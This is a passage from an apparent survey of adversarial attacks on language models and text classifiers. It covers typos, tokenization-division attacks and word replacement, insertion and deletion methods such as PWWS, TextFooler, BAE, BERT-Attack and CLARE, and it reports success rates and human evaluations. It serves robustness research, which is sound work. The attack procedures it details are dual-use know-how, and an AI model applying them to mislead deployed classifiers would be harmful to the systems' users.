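The open models answered 1,000 questions from each set, with three different random samples, while the two OpenAI models answered only 100 from each. That is too few to be confident in Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. On HellaSwag, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored three points higher with swapped letters than without errors.

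Fillers changed the accuracy of the open models by less than two points on every set. Inserting a filler is a token edit, so this is some evidence that random insertions that keep the meaning do little harm. It is much weaker evidence about insertions chosen by an attacker.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage from typos to the tokenizer, which splits a misspelled word into pieces that rarely occur together. Among questions that the open models had answered correctly when the text had no errors, each increase of one standard deviation in splitting was associated with nearly double the odds of a wrong answer. But splitting can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned text split words more often than swapped letters did, yet accuracy on GSM8K was 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters, compared with 95% without errors. Zhu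 and colleagues suggest that the scanning errors left pieces that the model had seen before.

The same test included homophones, real words that speech recognition confuses with the intended ones. These caused no extra splitting, and accuracy stayed at 93%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) similarly found that homophones lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 60.9%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Korean, which groups its letters into syllable blocks, errors in the letters hurt more than missing spaces. This was also true of the larger models tested, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

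Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may come from edits that change the problem. When letter swaps affected a number in a GSM8K problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they didn't. Swapping the digits of 24, for example, gives 42, which changes the problem. A model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong, though a human reader couldn't recover the original number either. Zhu and colleagues note that no corrector could recover it, but they still describe the edits as preserving the meaning.

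A spelling checker did not reliably restore the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost to typos, although Zhang and colleagues say that spelling checkers can easily correct such errors. On 100 questions from each set, the checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K. With swapped letters, it made accuracy worse on both, because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with the wrong real word. Asking the model to repair the text before answering reduced its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote passages that the questions depended on.

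### The same text divided differently

A typo changes both a word's spelling and its division into subwords. To separate the two, researchers can keep the text the same and change only the division. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which a tokenizer might keep whole but could also split into re + v + ol + ution if its vocabulary contains those pieces.

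For a text x and a vocabulary V, the possible divisions are

T(x) = {(v₁, …, vₘ) : every vᵢ is in V, and v₁v₂…vₘ = x}.

With this small vocabulary, "revolution" can be divided in nine ways. A text of 20 such words could be divided in 9²⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁹. Steger and colleagues therefore searched by repeatedly making small changes to the division and keeping the change that most favoured a wrong answer.

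A Llama model with about a billion parameters, trained to answer questions about the letters in words, scored 94.0% with the usual division of text into tokens, 64.2% with random divisions and only 6.1% with divisions found by the search. Training on many random divisions of each text raised the last figure to as much as 69.6% and didn't make the model slower to use.

These drops are so large partly because the task is about spelling. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, random divisions lowered the score of a larger Llama model, of about eight billion parameters, by two to seven points. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, also found that a model could usually still do the task when the text was divided differently. It solved some programming problems only with an unusual division. During training, the model's internal representations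 of different divisions became more alike but never identical.

Comparing these results with those for typos suggests that the wrong letters in typos do more damage than the extra splits they cause. Random divisions lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy by 1.9 points on PIQA and 4.6 on HellaSwag. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, neighbouring-key errors in a tenth of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 17.2 and 12.0 points on the same two sets. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, including that Steger and colleagues showed the model ten solved examples first.

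The attacker has to be able to submit subwords directly. Someone typing into a chat window normally can't, because the tokenizer determines how the text is split. Since the attack leaves the text unchanged, it needs no constraint on meaning or grammar, and a spelling corrector is useless against it.

### Borderline cases

Changing one letter can produce another real word. *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) gives the example of "fee risks" written for "few risks". Although the edit is a misspelling, the model receives a familiar word, as it would after a token replacement. Such errors are also harder to correct. The paper's method, which uses the surrounding words, fixed about 93% of all test errors but only 70% of those that were real words.

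Readers can probably repair "fee risks" because it makes little sense, but they can't repair "The film is now good" if the original was "The film is not good". A limit of one changed character per text would allow this edit even though it reverses the review, so a misspelling attack also needs a rule that protects meaning. Pruthi and colleagues' ban on editing short words and function words happens to block this edit.

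Edits to a word's inflection also overlap with misspellings. Changing "film" to "films", as in the Philip Glass review, adds one letter, but most researchers would count it as a word replacement because the result is a correct form. A spelling corrector would not change it, though a grammar checker might flag it, depending on the rest of the sentence.

Token edits can also replace a word with a phrase. Changing "cd" to "compact disc" takes one replacement and one insertion, so a limit of one edit would forbid it even though the meaning is identical. An attack that only looks up single-word synonyms would never find this change.

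Replacing enough words with synonyms can turn a sentence into a paraphrase. Morris and colleagues describe synonym replacement as an easier way to produce some paraphrases. The previous section's paraphrase, "The story is slight, yet the performances are superb", differs from the original in six of its nine words but keeps the same structure. TextFooler couldn't produce this sentence, because the plural "performances" requires changing "is" to "are", and TextFooler leaves function words unchanged.

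Some paraphrases are hard to reach by replacing one word at a time. "The acting is wonderful, but the plot is thin" uses the same words as the original and means nearly the same, though the emphasis is different. Getting there takes four replacements, and making only some of them gives sentences such as "The acting is thin, but the acting is wonderful". An attack that checks the meaning after every replacement would reject these and probably never reach the final sentence. A series of token edits therefore differs from a paraphrase mostly in how the attacker searches, since the finished texts can be the same.

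### The label "word-level"

Papers often sort attacks into character-level, word-level and sentence-level, but they define these levels differently. Zhang and colleagues count reordering as word-level, and group paraphrases and inserted irrelevant sentences as sentence-level, although only paraphrases are meant to keep the original meaning. In a section on character-level attacks, *SWE2* (2024), a paper on hate speech detection, describes adding a space inside a word as word-level because it makes two words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts typos and extra spaces as word-level changes, but counts replacing words with others of similar meaning as paraphrasing.

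A large drop in accuracy under "word-level" edits may therefore come from typos or spacing, in which case it isn't evidence about synonyms. The operations listed in a paper's methods section are a better guide to what was tested than the label.

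## Replacing tokens: where the substitutes come from

Word-replacement attacks have taken their candidate substitutes from dictionaries, word vectors, masked language models such as BERT and, more recently, large language models. The source matters a great deal because most attacks pick the candidate that most disturbs the target model's output, so bad substitutes in the set can easily end up in the text.

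Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate the problem with a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". The reviewer uses "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, for which WordNet, a lexical database that groups English synonyms by sense, lists only "commend". For the sense of pushing for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home during a pandemic, it lists "urge" and "advocate". "I highly commend it" is a little stiff but keeps the review's meaning, while "I highly urge it" hardly makes sense.

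### Dictionaries

PWWS, the attack that changed a date to "1 Probability 2004" in an earlier example, takes its candidates from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, describe the procedure. For each word wᵢ in a text x with correct label y, PWWS collects all the WordNet synonyms of wᵢ into a set Lᵢ. It tries each of them in the sentence and keeps the one that lowers the model's probability for y the most:

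wᵢ* = argmax over w′ in Lᵢ of [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)],

where x′ is the text with w′ in place of wᵢ.

PWWS assumes that a word's dictionary synonyms are also synonyms in the sentence. It doesn't work out which sense the sentence uses, so "commend", "urge" and "advocate" become candidates for "recommend". Suppose a classifier gives a review a 98% probability of being positive, and this falls to 95% with "commend", 88% with "advocate" and 80% with "urge". PWWS picks "urge" because it lowers the probability most. This selection step may even favour wrong senses, since a word that doesn't belong in the sentence is probably more likely to change the model's prediction. TextAttack's version of PWWS does little to prevent this, as its only limits are that it can't edit the same word twice or edit stop words, which are very common words such as "the".

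WordNet also lists the same spelling under several parts of speech. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "use", which has the synonym "exploitation" as a noun and "practice" as a verb. The method keeps only the synonyms with the most frequent part of speech in the list. This rule removes some nonsense but ignores the sentence, so it can also discard the part of speech that the sentence needs.

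A synonym can have the right sense and still express a different attitude. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a reviewer called a film "funny as hell", and PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", which switched the classifier's answer from positive to negative. Both words can describe something that makes people laugh, but a critic who calls a film laughable usually means that it is bad. A list of synonyms doesn't record this difference.

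If a word names a person, place or organisation, PWWS adds one more candidate substitute, the most frequent name of the same type in texts with other labels. Ren and colleagues say that this changes the meaning only slightly, but it can make a text false. If "Baghdad" were the most common place name in articles on other topics, PWWS could substitute it for the location of a football match. The article would then be wrong about where the match took place, though its correct label would still be sport. The new name would also add evidence for a different topic.

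Chiang and Lee measured how often PWWS picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. They examined 26,600 word replacements from 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had produced against a BERT news classifier. They used a program to assign a sense to each original word, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. 20.2% of the replacements were. Another 75.4% were synonyms only in some other sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. They conclude that the attack's 57% success rate is unsurprising, since most of the replacements are questionable.

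An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different figures for the same 26,600 words, 16.2% and 73.2%, using a procedure it describes as similar. Choosing senses automatically also introduces errors, but these probably matter less for the total than for any single word. PWWS draws on all of a word's senses, so many of the replacements would belong to other senses whichever one the program assigned. The broad finding that only about a fifth of the replacements match the sense in context seems fairly reliable, if one accepts WordNet's division of words into senses.

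HowNet, another lexical database, labels words with sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, give the example of "apple", which has sememes for both fruit and computers. Their attack adds HowNet's suggestions to WordNet's. It accepts a word as a candidate if it has the same part of speech as the original and shares at least one sememe with it. The assumption is that words with a common sememe are interchangeable.

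Zang and colleagues found in 2020 that HowNet supplies more candidates than WordNet. However, the relation between the words is looser. If sharing the fruit sememe is enough, "pear" can replace "apple". And because a match on any one of a word's sememes is enough, the rule doesn't determine which sense of "recommend" the reviewer meant.

An attack that looks up one word at a time in either database can break fixed phrases. Yang and colleagues mention "high school" becoming "tall school" and "New York" becoming "Fresh York". Their attack therefore checks each pair of neighbouring words first. If the pair has synonyms of its own, the attack replaces it as a unit, so "primary school" can become "elementary school". This fixes the broken phrases, but not every replacement is equivalent. Yang and colleagues also list "data mining" as a replacement for "machine learning", though the two are different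 fields.

### Neighbours in a space of word vectors

A dictionary contains only what its editors put in it. Word vectors come from large amounts of ordinary text. Training gives each word a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The candidates for a word are its k nearest neighbours.

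Choosing substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours among word vectors assumes that words used in similar contexts mean similar things. Opposites are the most obvious exception, since people write "expensive" and "cheap" in the same kinds of sentence. Yang and colleagues list "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly" as the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. An attack that uses these vectors to edit a review can therefore reverse the reviewer's opinion and still be counted as a success.

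Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, corrects for this. It takes finished word vectors and adjusts them so that synonyms move closer together and antonyms move apart. The following angles are invented, but they show the effect on the neighbours of "recommend":

| | Angle before | Cosine before | Angle after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commend | 40° | 0.77 | 10° | 0.98 |
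| discourage | 20° | 0.94 | 100° | −0.17 |

Before the adjustment, "discourage" is the nearer neighbour and the first candidate. Afterwards, it is far down the list.

TextFooler takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) say in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that the attack preserves meaning and grammar. Counter-fitting does seem to exclude antonyms. Chiang and Lee found essentially none among the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced.

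But each spelling still has only one vector for all its senses, so "recommend" gets the same candidates in a film review as in a travel warning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note in *BAE* that a method of this kind might replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". Chiang and Lee print the neighbours of some words in a news headline about a private team that sets a launch date for a spacecraft. The neighbours of "private" include "soldier", those of "sets" include "gambling" and "betting", and some, such as "jeu" and "grupo", aren't even English. TextFooler turned "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" into "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline", which few readers would understand.

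One way around this is to give each occurrence of a word its own vector. BERT produces such vectors, because its internal representation of a word depends on the rest of the sentence. For SemAttack, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word, ran them through BERT and stored the word's vector from each sentence. To find substitutes for a word, the attack computes its vector in the sentence being edited, finds the nearest stored vectors and keeps the words that occur often among them.

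The neighbours then differ by sense. For "experienced" as an adjective, as in "an experienced sales representative", they include "skilled" and "trained". For the verb, as in "what I've experienced here", they include "encountered" and "saw". The method might also separate the reviewer's "recommend" from the travel agent's, though both are verbs and their contexts overlap more. It needs no dictionary, so it can work in any language that has a suitable BERT model, and Wang and colleagues tried it on Chinese. It still assumes that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, and it has no step specifically for separating opposites.

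### Masked language models

BERT can also propose substitutes directly, because it was trained largely to predict hidden words. An attacker can hide a word in the sentence and use the model's most probable guesses as candidates. These candidates usually fit the grammar, and the surrounding words help rule out senses that don't belong.

Substitutes predicted by a masked language model often fit the context but change the meaning, although the method assumes they will preserve it. This happens because the original word is hidden from the model. For "I highly ___ it", "doubt" is a good guess. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that for "the food was good", the model may suggest "bad". Their attack, BAE, masks the word in this way and relies on later filters to remove such candidates.

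*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when generating substitutes. Li and colleagues argue that if an attack hides "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence favours "cat" over "dog". They therefore give BERT the original sentence and take its K most probable words at each position, so the predictions depend on the original word as well as its neighbours. This is also faster because one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position, whereas masking needs a new pass for each word. The attack does use masks in its first step, when it hides each word in turn to find which ones most affect the target model's output.

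Later papers have confused the two attacks. Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE doesn't, the reverse of what the original papers describe. TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, the code that many researchers use to run both attacks, matches the original papers. It masks the word for BAE and for a later attack, CLARE, but takes BERT-Attack's candidates from the unmasked text.

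Words that BERT splits into several subwords need an extra step. If a word has t pieces and BERT gives K predictions for each, there are Kᵗ combinations. With K = 48, the value that Chiang and Lee list for BERT-Attack, a three-piece word has 110,592 combinations. Li and colleagues rank the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable they are under the model, and keep the best K. TextAttack's code also sorts them by perplexity, but then discards the sorted list and returns the first combinations it generated. Its results may therefore differ from those of the published method for longer and rarer words. The effect on success rates is probably modest, since the accuracy of a Yelp review classifier under attack rose only from 5.1% to 7.1% when Li and colleagues skipped such words.

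One of Li and colleagues' examples contains the test sentence. In a long review that ended with "i highly recommend it", BERT-Attack changed "highly" to "inordinately", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. "Inordinately" normally means "excessively", so the new sentence is odd, but a reader would still understand that the reviewer liked the film.

Showing BERT the original word reduces the number of antonyms it suggests but doesn't eliminate them. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original word. In another of their examples, from an entailment task, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The second sentence in the pair was "All of the rooms have balconies off of them", and the model's answer changed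 from contradiction to neutral. They count this as a success, but "many" makes a stronger claim than "some". Strictly speaking, neither word rules out "all", so neutral is a defensible answer.

In a third arrangement, described in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) give BERT the original sentence followed by the masked copy, so the missing word is still in the input when the model fills the gap. They then discard candidates that are too far from the original word in the counter-fitted space. In one review, TextFooler changed "a portrait of grace in this world" to "a spitting of grace in this universe", presumably because of the phrase "spitting image". Their attack produced "a sketch of beauty in this world", which is much more natural. They acknowledge that some of their candidates still aren't synonyms.

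BAE's typical errors are more serious. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces several from film reviews. In one, "this silly film" became "this wonderful film", so a classifier would have had good reason to read the edited text as praise. In another, the title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" became "Stupid Teenagers I Died".

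### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee compared three of these sources on the words that TextFooler had replaced in its attacks on news articles. For each word, they generated 30 candidates from each source and used WordNet to sort them by kind. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30.

| Source | Synonym in the right sense | Synonym in another sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
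|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 means that at most 22% of the words had a synonym in the right sense among their 30 counter-fitted neighbours. For substitutes generated by BERT with the word masked, the figure is at most 8%. Leaving the word visible produced more synonyms, as Li and colleagues expected, but also slightly more antonyms.

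TextFooler's later steps did not pick out the few good candidates. Of the 49,510 words it replaced in successful attacks on the BERT news classifier, 0.8% were replaced with synonyms in the right sense and 90.9% with words in the last category, almost exactly the proportions in the candidate lists.

These numbers depend on WordNet, which Chiang and Lee defend as a minimum requirement. They accept that a synonym may not fit its sentence, but think a word that isn't even a synonym is less likely to preserve the meaning. They treat the last category as mostly unrelated words, although they didn't ask human readers to judge it.

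WordNet is probably too strict, partly because it keeps the maximum score low. "Recommend" has only one synonym in the reviewer's sense, so even a perfect source that had to produce 30 candidates could score no higher than 1. A fairer measure would be how many of the available synonyms each source found, which the averages don't show.

A substitute can also preserve the meaning of a sentence without being a synonym. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed "Vile and tacky are best adjectives to describe it" to "Vile and tacky are best words to describe it". "Word" is a broader term than "adjective", but the change doesn't affect the meaning of the review. In the headline about the spacecraft, one of BERT's substitutes for "sets" was "announces". The two verbs aren't synonyms, but the edited headline would be just as accurate because, according to the article, the team had announced the date.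 WordNet also divides some words into closely related senses, and a synonym from a neighbouring sense may not change the meaning of the sentence.

But most candidates fail even a more generous standard. For "team" in the same headline, a lenient reader might accept "group" and "squad" from the counter-fitted neighbours, "group" and "company" from BERT with the word masked, and "group", "company", "firm" and "crew" from BERT with the word visible. Each source therefore gives two to four acceptable candidates out of 30, many times more than Chiang and Lee's averages. The other candidates include "appliance", "helicopter" and "button". This is only one word, and other readers would accept different candidates. Still, it suggests that WordNet makes the sources look worse than they are, but that most candidates are indeed unusable.

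A strict count of WordNet synonyms can also be too lenient. It would include "laughable", although that replacement arguably turns praise into an insult.

Shorter lists would contain fewer bad words, since the best candidates tend to come first, but attacks rarely use them because they lower the success rate. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack succeeded more often as K increased. They report that the automatic similarity score fell by less than 2% and take this as evidence that the extra candidates were reasonable. Chiang and Lee's lists make that hard to believe, and the score may be insensitive to the damage.

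### Asking a large language model

A large language model can take both the sentence and an instruction about meaning. In LLM-Attack, Wang and colleagues give the model a sentence and one of its words, and ask for synonyms that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar, ranked by how similar the new sentence would be to the original. For the test sentence, the prompt would include "I highly recommend it", so the model might leave out "urge" when proposing substitutes for "recommend".

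Asking a language model for synonyms assumes that it will follow the instructions. Wang and colleagues used ChatGLM-Pro and set its temperature to 0, which makes the output relatively stable. They asked for 15 synonyms per word after testing different numbers on 50 film reviews. A word such as "recommend" has only one WordNet synonym in the right sense, so the model has to go well beyond strict synonyms to fill the list. The model can also add text that isn't a list of words, and they used a similarity check partly to catch this. They also stopped the attack from changing names and pronouns, because earlier attacks had often damaged them.

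These extra constraints make comparisons with older attacks tricky, so Wang and colleagues also ran those attacks with the same constraints. They targeted a BERT sentiment classifier, using 500 texts from each collection.

| Attack | Success on short film reviews | Success on IMDB film reviews | Success on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original constraints | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
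| TextFooler, same constraints as LLM-Attack | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original constraints | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, same constraints as LLM-Attack | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Because the constraints were the same, the differences should come mostly from the candidates. LLM-Attack did better than BAE but worse than TextFooler. The comparison favours TextFooler somewhat, because one of the constraints limits the distance between word vectors, and TextFooler chooses its candidates by that distance.

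Two human evaluators then read the successful examples from the three attacks, which all used the same constraints. They gave the correct label to 90.2% of the original texts, 89.1% of LLM-Attack's, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 39.1% of BAE's and 56.5% of TextFooler's. Two evaluators are very few, and a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes, but they suspected LLM-Attack's texts much less often.

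An attack with better candidates can still produce fewer usable examples. If the evaluators' figures held for the IMDB reviews, TextFooler would produce about 60 examples whose label is still correct for every 100 reviews it attacked, and LLM-Attack about 48. Someone who wants to find as many of a classifier's errors as possible might still prefer TextFooler and discard the bad examples by hand, but the language model's suggestions would work better for a text that also has to get past a human reader.

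## Inserting and deleting tokens

An attack can require a replacement to be a synonym of the original word or to have the same part of speech, but an inserted word has no counterpart in the original to compare it with. Insertions usually add information, and deletions usually remove some. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) say in *AdvExpander* that attackers use both edits much less than replacement because the result is more likely to be invalid.

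Both edits also change the length of the text and shift every later token by one position. If "Well" is added to the front of a ten-word review, a position-by-position comparison will find differences almost everywhere, although the Levenshtein distance is only 1. Systems that rely on token positions can have the same problem. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) tested ways of hiding a statistical mark in machine-written text and found that random token edits did slightly more damage to a method that needs the text to line up exactly with a fixed key than to one that allows flexible alignment.

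### How much one word can change

The edits below all have a distance of 1. Reading from left to right gives an insertion, and from right to left a deletion.

| Kind of token | Without it | With it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional function word | I thought the acting was good | I thought that the acting was good | Nothing |
| Redundant modifier | The outcome surprised us | The final outcome surprised us | Almost nothing |
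| Intensifier | I recommend it | I highly recommend it | The strength of the opinion |
| Restrictive modifier | The rooms have balconies | The upstairs rooms have balconies | Which rooms the claim covers |
| Negation | The acting is wonderful | The acting is not wonderful | The verdict |

Limiting the number of edits doesn't separate edits that preserve meaning from those that change it. Considering the kind of token isn't always enough either, because whether it is safe to insert or delete a restrictive modifier depends on the rest of the sentence. "Some upstairs rooms have balconies" stays true if an attack deletes "upstairs", but inserting "upstairs" into "Some rooms have balconies" can make it false. With "all" or "no" instead of "some", insertion is safe and deletion can make the sentence false, for the same reason that a negation made it unsafe to replace "poodle" with "dog".

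### One sentence, three edits

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, describe CLARE, which can replace, insert and merge tokens. (They are a different group from the developers of BERT-Attack.) CLARE puts a blank in the text and fills it with a token z from a masked language model:

insert(x, i) = x₁ … xᵢ z xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ

merge(x, i) = x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ z xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ

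Take the sentence "The lead actor is wonderful", with its words numbered from 1 to 5.

- Insertion after word 1 gives "The ___ lead actor is wonderful". If the model suggests "talented", the sentence now has six words and means much the same, since the review already praises the actor.
- Merging words 2 and 3 gives "The ___ is wonderful". Filling the blank with "star" leaves four words and keeps most of the meaning.
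- Deletion is a merge that keeps one of the two words. Filling the same blank with "actor" deletes "lead", so the reader no longer knows which actor the review praises.

The order of the edits matters because each insertion or merge shifts the positions of the words after it. If CLARE inserts "talented" first, "lead actor" moves to positions 3 and 4, and a merge planned for positions 2 and 3 would remove "talented lead". CLARE chooses all its edits before making any, so it has to update the positions of the remaining edits after each insertion or merge.

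CLARE's candidate set contains the tokens that have a high enough probability under the masked language model and keep the whole text similar enough to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. CLARE picks the candidate that most lowers the target model's probability for the correct label. Suppose "truly", "simply" and "not" are all probable enough to fill the blank in "The lead actor is ___ wonderful". "Not" fits the grammar and will probably lower the correct label's probability most, so CLARE will choose it unless the similarity test rejects it.

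### Filling blanks with a masked language model

BAE, introduced in the previous section, can insert words as well as replace them. It starts with the word that matters most to the target model's answer and either masks that word or adds a mask beside it. It then takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the mask and discards any that lower the text's similarity to the original below 0.8. If any of the remaining edits changes the model's answer, BAE returns the edited text most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the edit that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer and moves on to the next most important word.

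Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions in 2020. The table gives their results against a BERT classifier that labelled short film reviews with 85.3% accuracy before the attack. The success rates are calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 64.0% | 0.902 |
| BAE, replace only | 44.1% | 48.3% | 0.871 |
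| BAE, insert only | 32.1% | 62.4% | 0.958 |
| BAE, replace or insert at each word | 20.3% | 76.1% | 0.941 |
| BAE, replace and then insert | 19.2% | 77.5% | 0.917 |

When BAE could choose between replacement and insertion at each word, it succeeded on 24.3% of the test reviews where replacement alone had failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone had failed.

High similarity scores are weak evidence that an edit kept the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan explain that insertion scores highest because every original word stays, in the original order. That is also true of inserting "not", which can reverse the meaning. Replacing and then inserting scored higher than replacing alone, yet human annotators recognised the intended sentiment less often. Averaged over three collections, they were right on 81.8% of the texts with both edits, 84.7% with replacements only and 93.1% of the originals. Garg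 and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence against relying on the score. The annotators didn't rate the insert-only version.

In one insert-only example, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier's prediction changed to negative, although "lovely" and "pleasant" make the sentence more favourable. "Platform" is a worse addition because it makes the sentence seem to be about a streaming service.

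BAE inserts words only beside the word it is targeting. Its insert-only version doesn't need that word to have been replaced first, although the CLARE paper says BAE does. CLARE considers all three edits at each position and keeps the most damaging one. It then applies the edits it kept, from most to least damaging, until the predicted label changes.

On news articles, CLARE succeeded against a BERT classifier 79.1% of the time and changed 6.1% of the words, with a similarity of 0.76. BERT-Attack succeeded 63.4% of the time, changed 7.9% and had a similarity of 0.71. On Yelp reviews, CLARE's success rate was 79.7% and its similarity 0.78. Li and colleagues also ran each edit separately on the news articles:

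| Edits allowed | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 |

Merging did worst partly because CLARE merges only within noun phrases, which helps keep the text grammatical. Counting changes is also less obvious for merges. CLARE counts a merge as one changed word if it keeps either of the two original words and as two if it keeps neither.

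A merge can work well when the context makes the meaning clear. In an article about talks between Sprint and Qualcomm, CLARE changed "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm", which refers to the same company. In the same sentence, it also changed "live television" to "cable television", which is harder to defend because the service was for mobile phones.

An insertion from an entailment task is more doubtful. In the first sentence, a woman snaps her fingers and eagerly says a word, "but nothing happened". The second says that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. CLARE inserted "unexpected" to give "nothing unexpected happened", and the model's answer changed from neutral to contradiction. The edited sentence follows from the original, but a reader will assume from it that the expected thing happened and the spell worked, which makes contradiction a reasonable answer.

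Such cases may not be typical. Crowd workers gave the expected label to 68% of the news articles CLARE had edited, compared with 71% of the originals. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure for the originals to overlap between categories such as business and technology.

### Adding whole modifiers

Shao and colleagues' AdvExpander inserts phrases. It parses the sentence and uses handwritten rules to find constituents, such as "most people", that can take another modifier. The modifier can be an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an appositive or a clause, as long as the constituent doesn't already have one of that type.

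AdvExpander then tries some insertions and keeps the three to five places where they hurt the target model's prediction most. A neural network trained on about a billion words generates modifiers for each place, and the attack adjusts the network's input to favour modifiers that mislead the target model. Among the texts that mislead it, the attack returns the one to which GPT-2, an older language model, assigns the highest probability.

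Adding a modifier normally changes a sentence's meaning, so AdvExpander is designed to preserve only the label. When two questions are paraphrases, or one sentence implies another, it adds the same modifier to a constituent they share. In one pair of questions about vehicle accessories, "most people" became "most people whom I interviewed" in both. This changed the meaning of each question, but the two were still paraphrases.

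For other pairs, AdvExpander can add a modifier to just one sentence, which can change the correct label. For example, "A man is walking" is neutral towards "A man is walking outside", but adding "outside" to the first sentence makes it imply the second. A model that then changes its prediction from neutral to entailment is correct.

The results against BERT are below, with success rates again calculated from the accuracies. Shao and colleagues reported human readers' accuracy instead of a similarity score.

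| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Average length before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (SNLI) | 90.7% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 23.8 → 36.8 words |
| Paraphrase (Quora questions) | 91.3% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 23.8 → 50.8 words |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.0% | 16.4% | 82.2% | 257.1 → 290.7 words |

BERT correctly labelled 96.4% of the original question pairs that were longer than the average successful attack, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. Human readers correctly labelled 80.0% of AdvExpander's question pairs, 85.0% of the originals and 71.5% of TextFooler's. For film reviews, they correctly labelled 84.5% of AdvExpander's, 88.0% of the originals and 84.0% of TextFooler's.

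Insertions seem to cause different failures than replacements do. Shao and colleagues retrained an entailment model on 80,000 word-replacement examples from TextFooler, and its accuracy under AdvExpander's insertions rose only from 23.8% to 24.1%. Models with certified robustness to word replacements also failed on these insertions, which their certificates don't cover.

### Random edits and a rule for accepting them

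BAE and CLARE always take the edit that looks best at the time. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, propose edits at random instead, using what they call the word manipulation process. Each step has three draws:

1. Choose whether to insert, replace or remove a word, with probabilities set by the attacker.
2. Choose a position, with higher probabilities for words that matter more to the classifier.
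3. Choose the word. For an insertion, it comes from a masked language model. For a replacement, it comes from the same model or from the nearest neighbours of the original word's vector.

Deleting a word doesn't involve choosing a new one, so the process would keep proposing the same few shortened texts. To prevent this, the attack carries out a proposed deletion with probability 1/k, where k is the number of top candidates for the other edits. If k is 50 and the three edits are equally likely to be proposed, only one step in 150 deletes a word.

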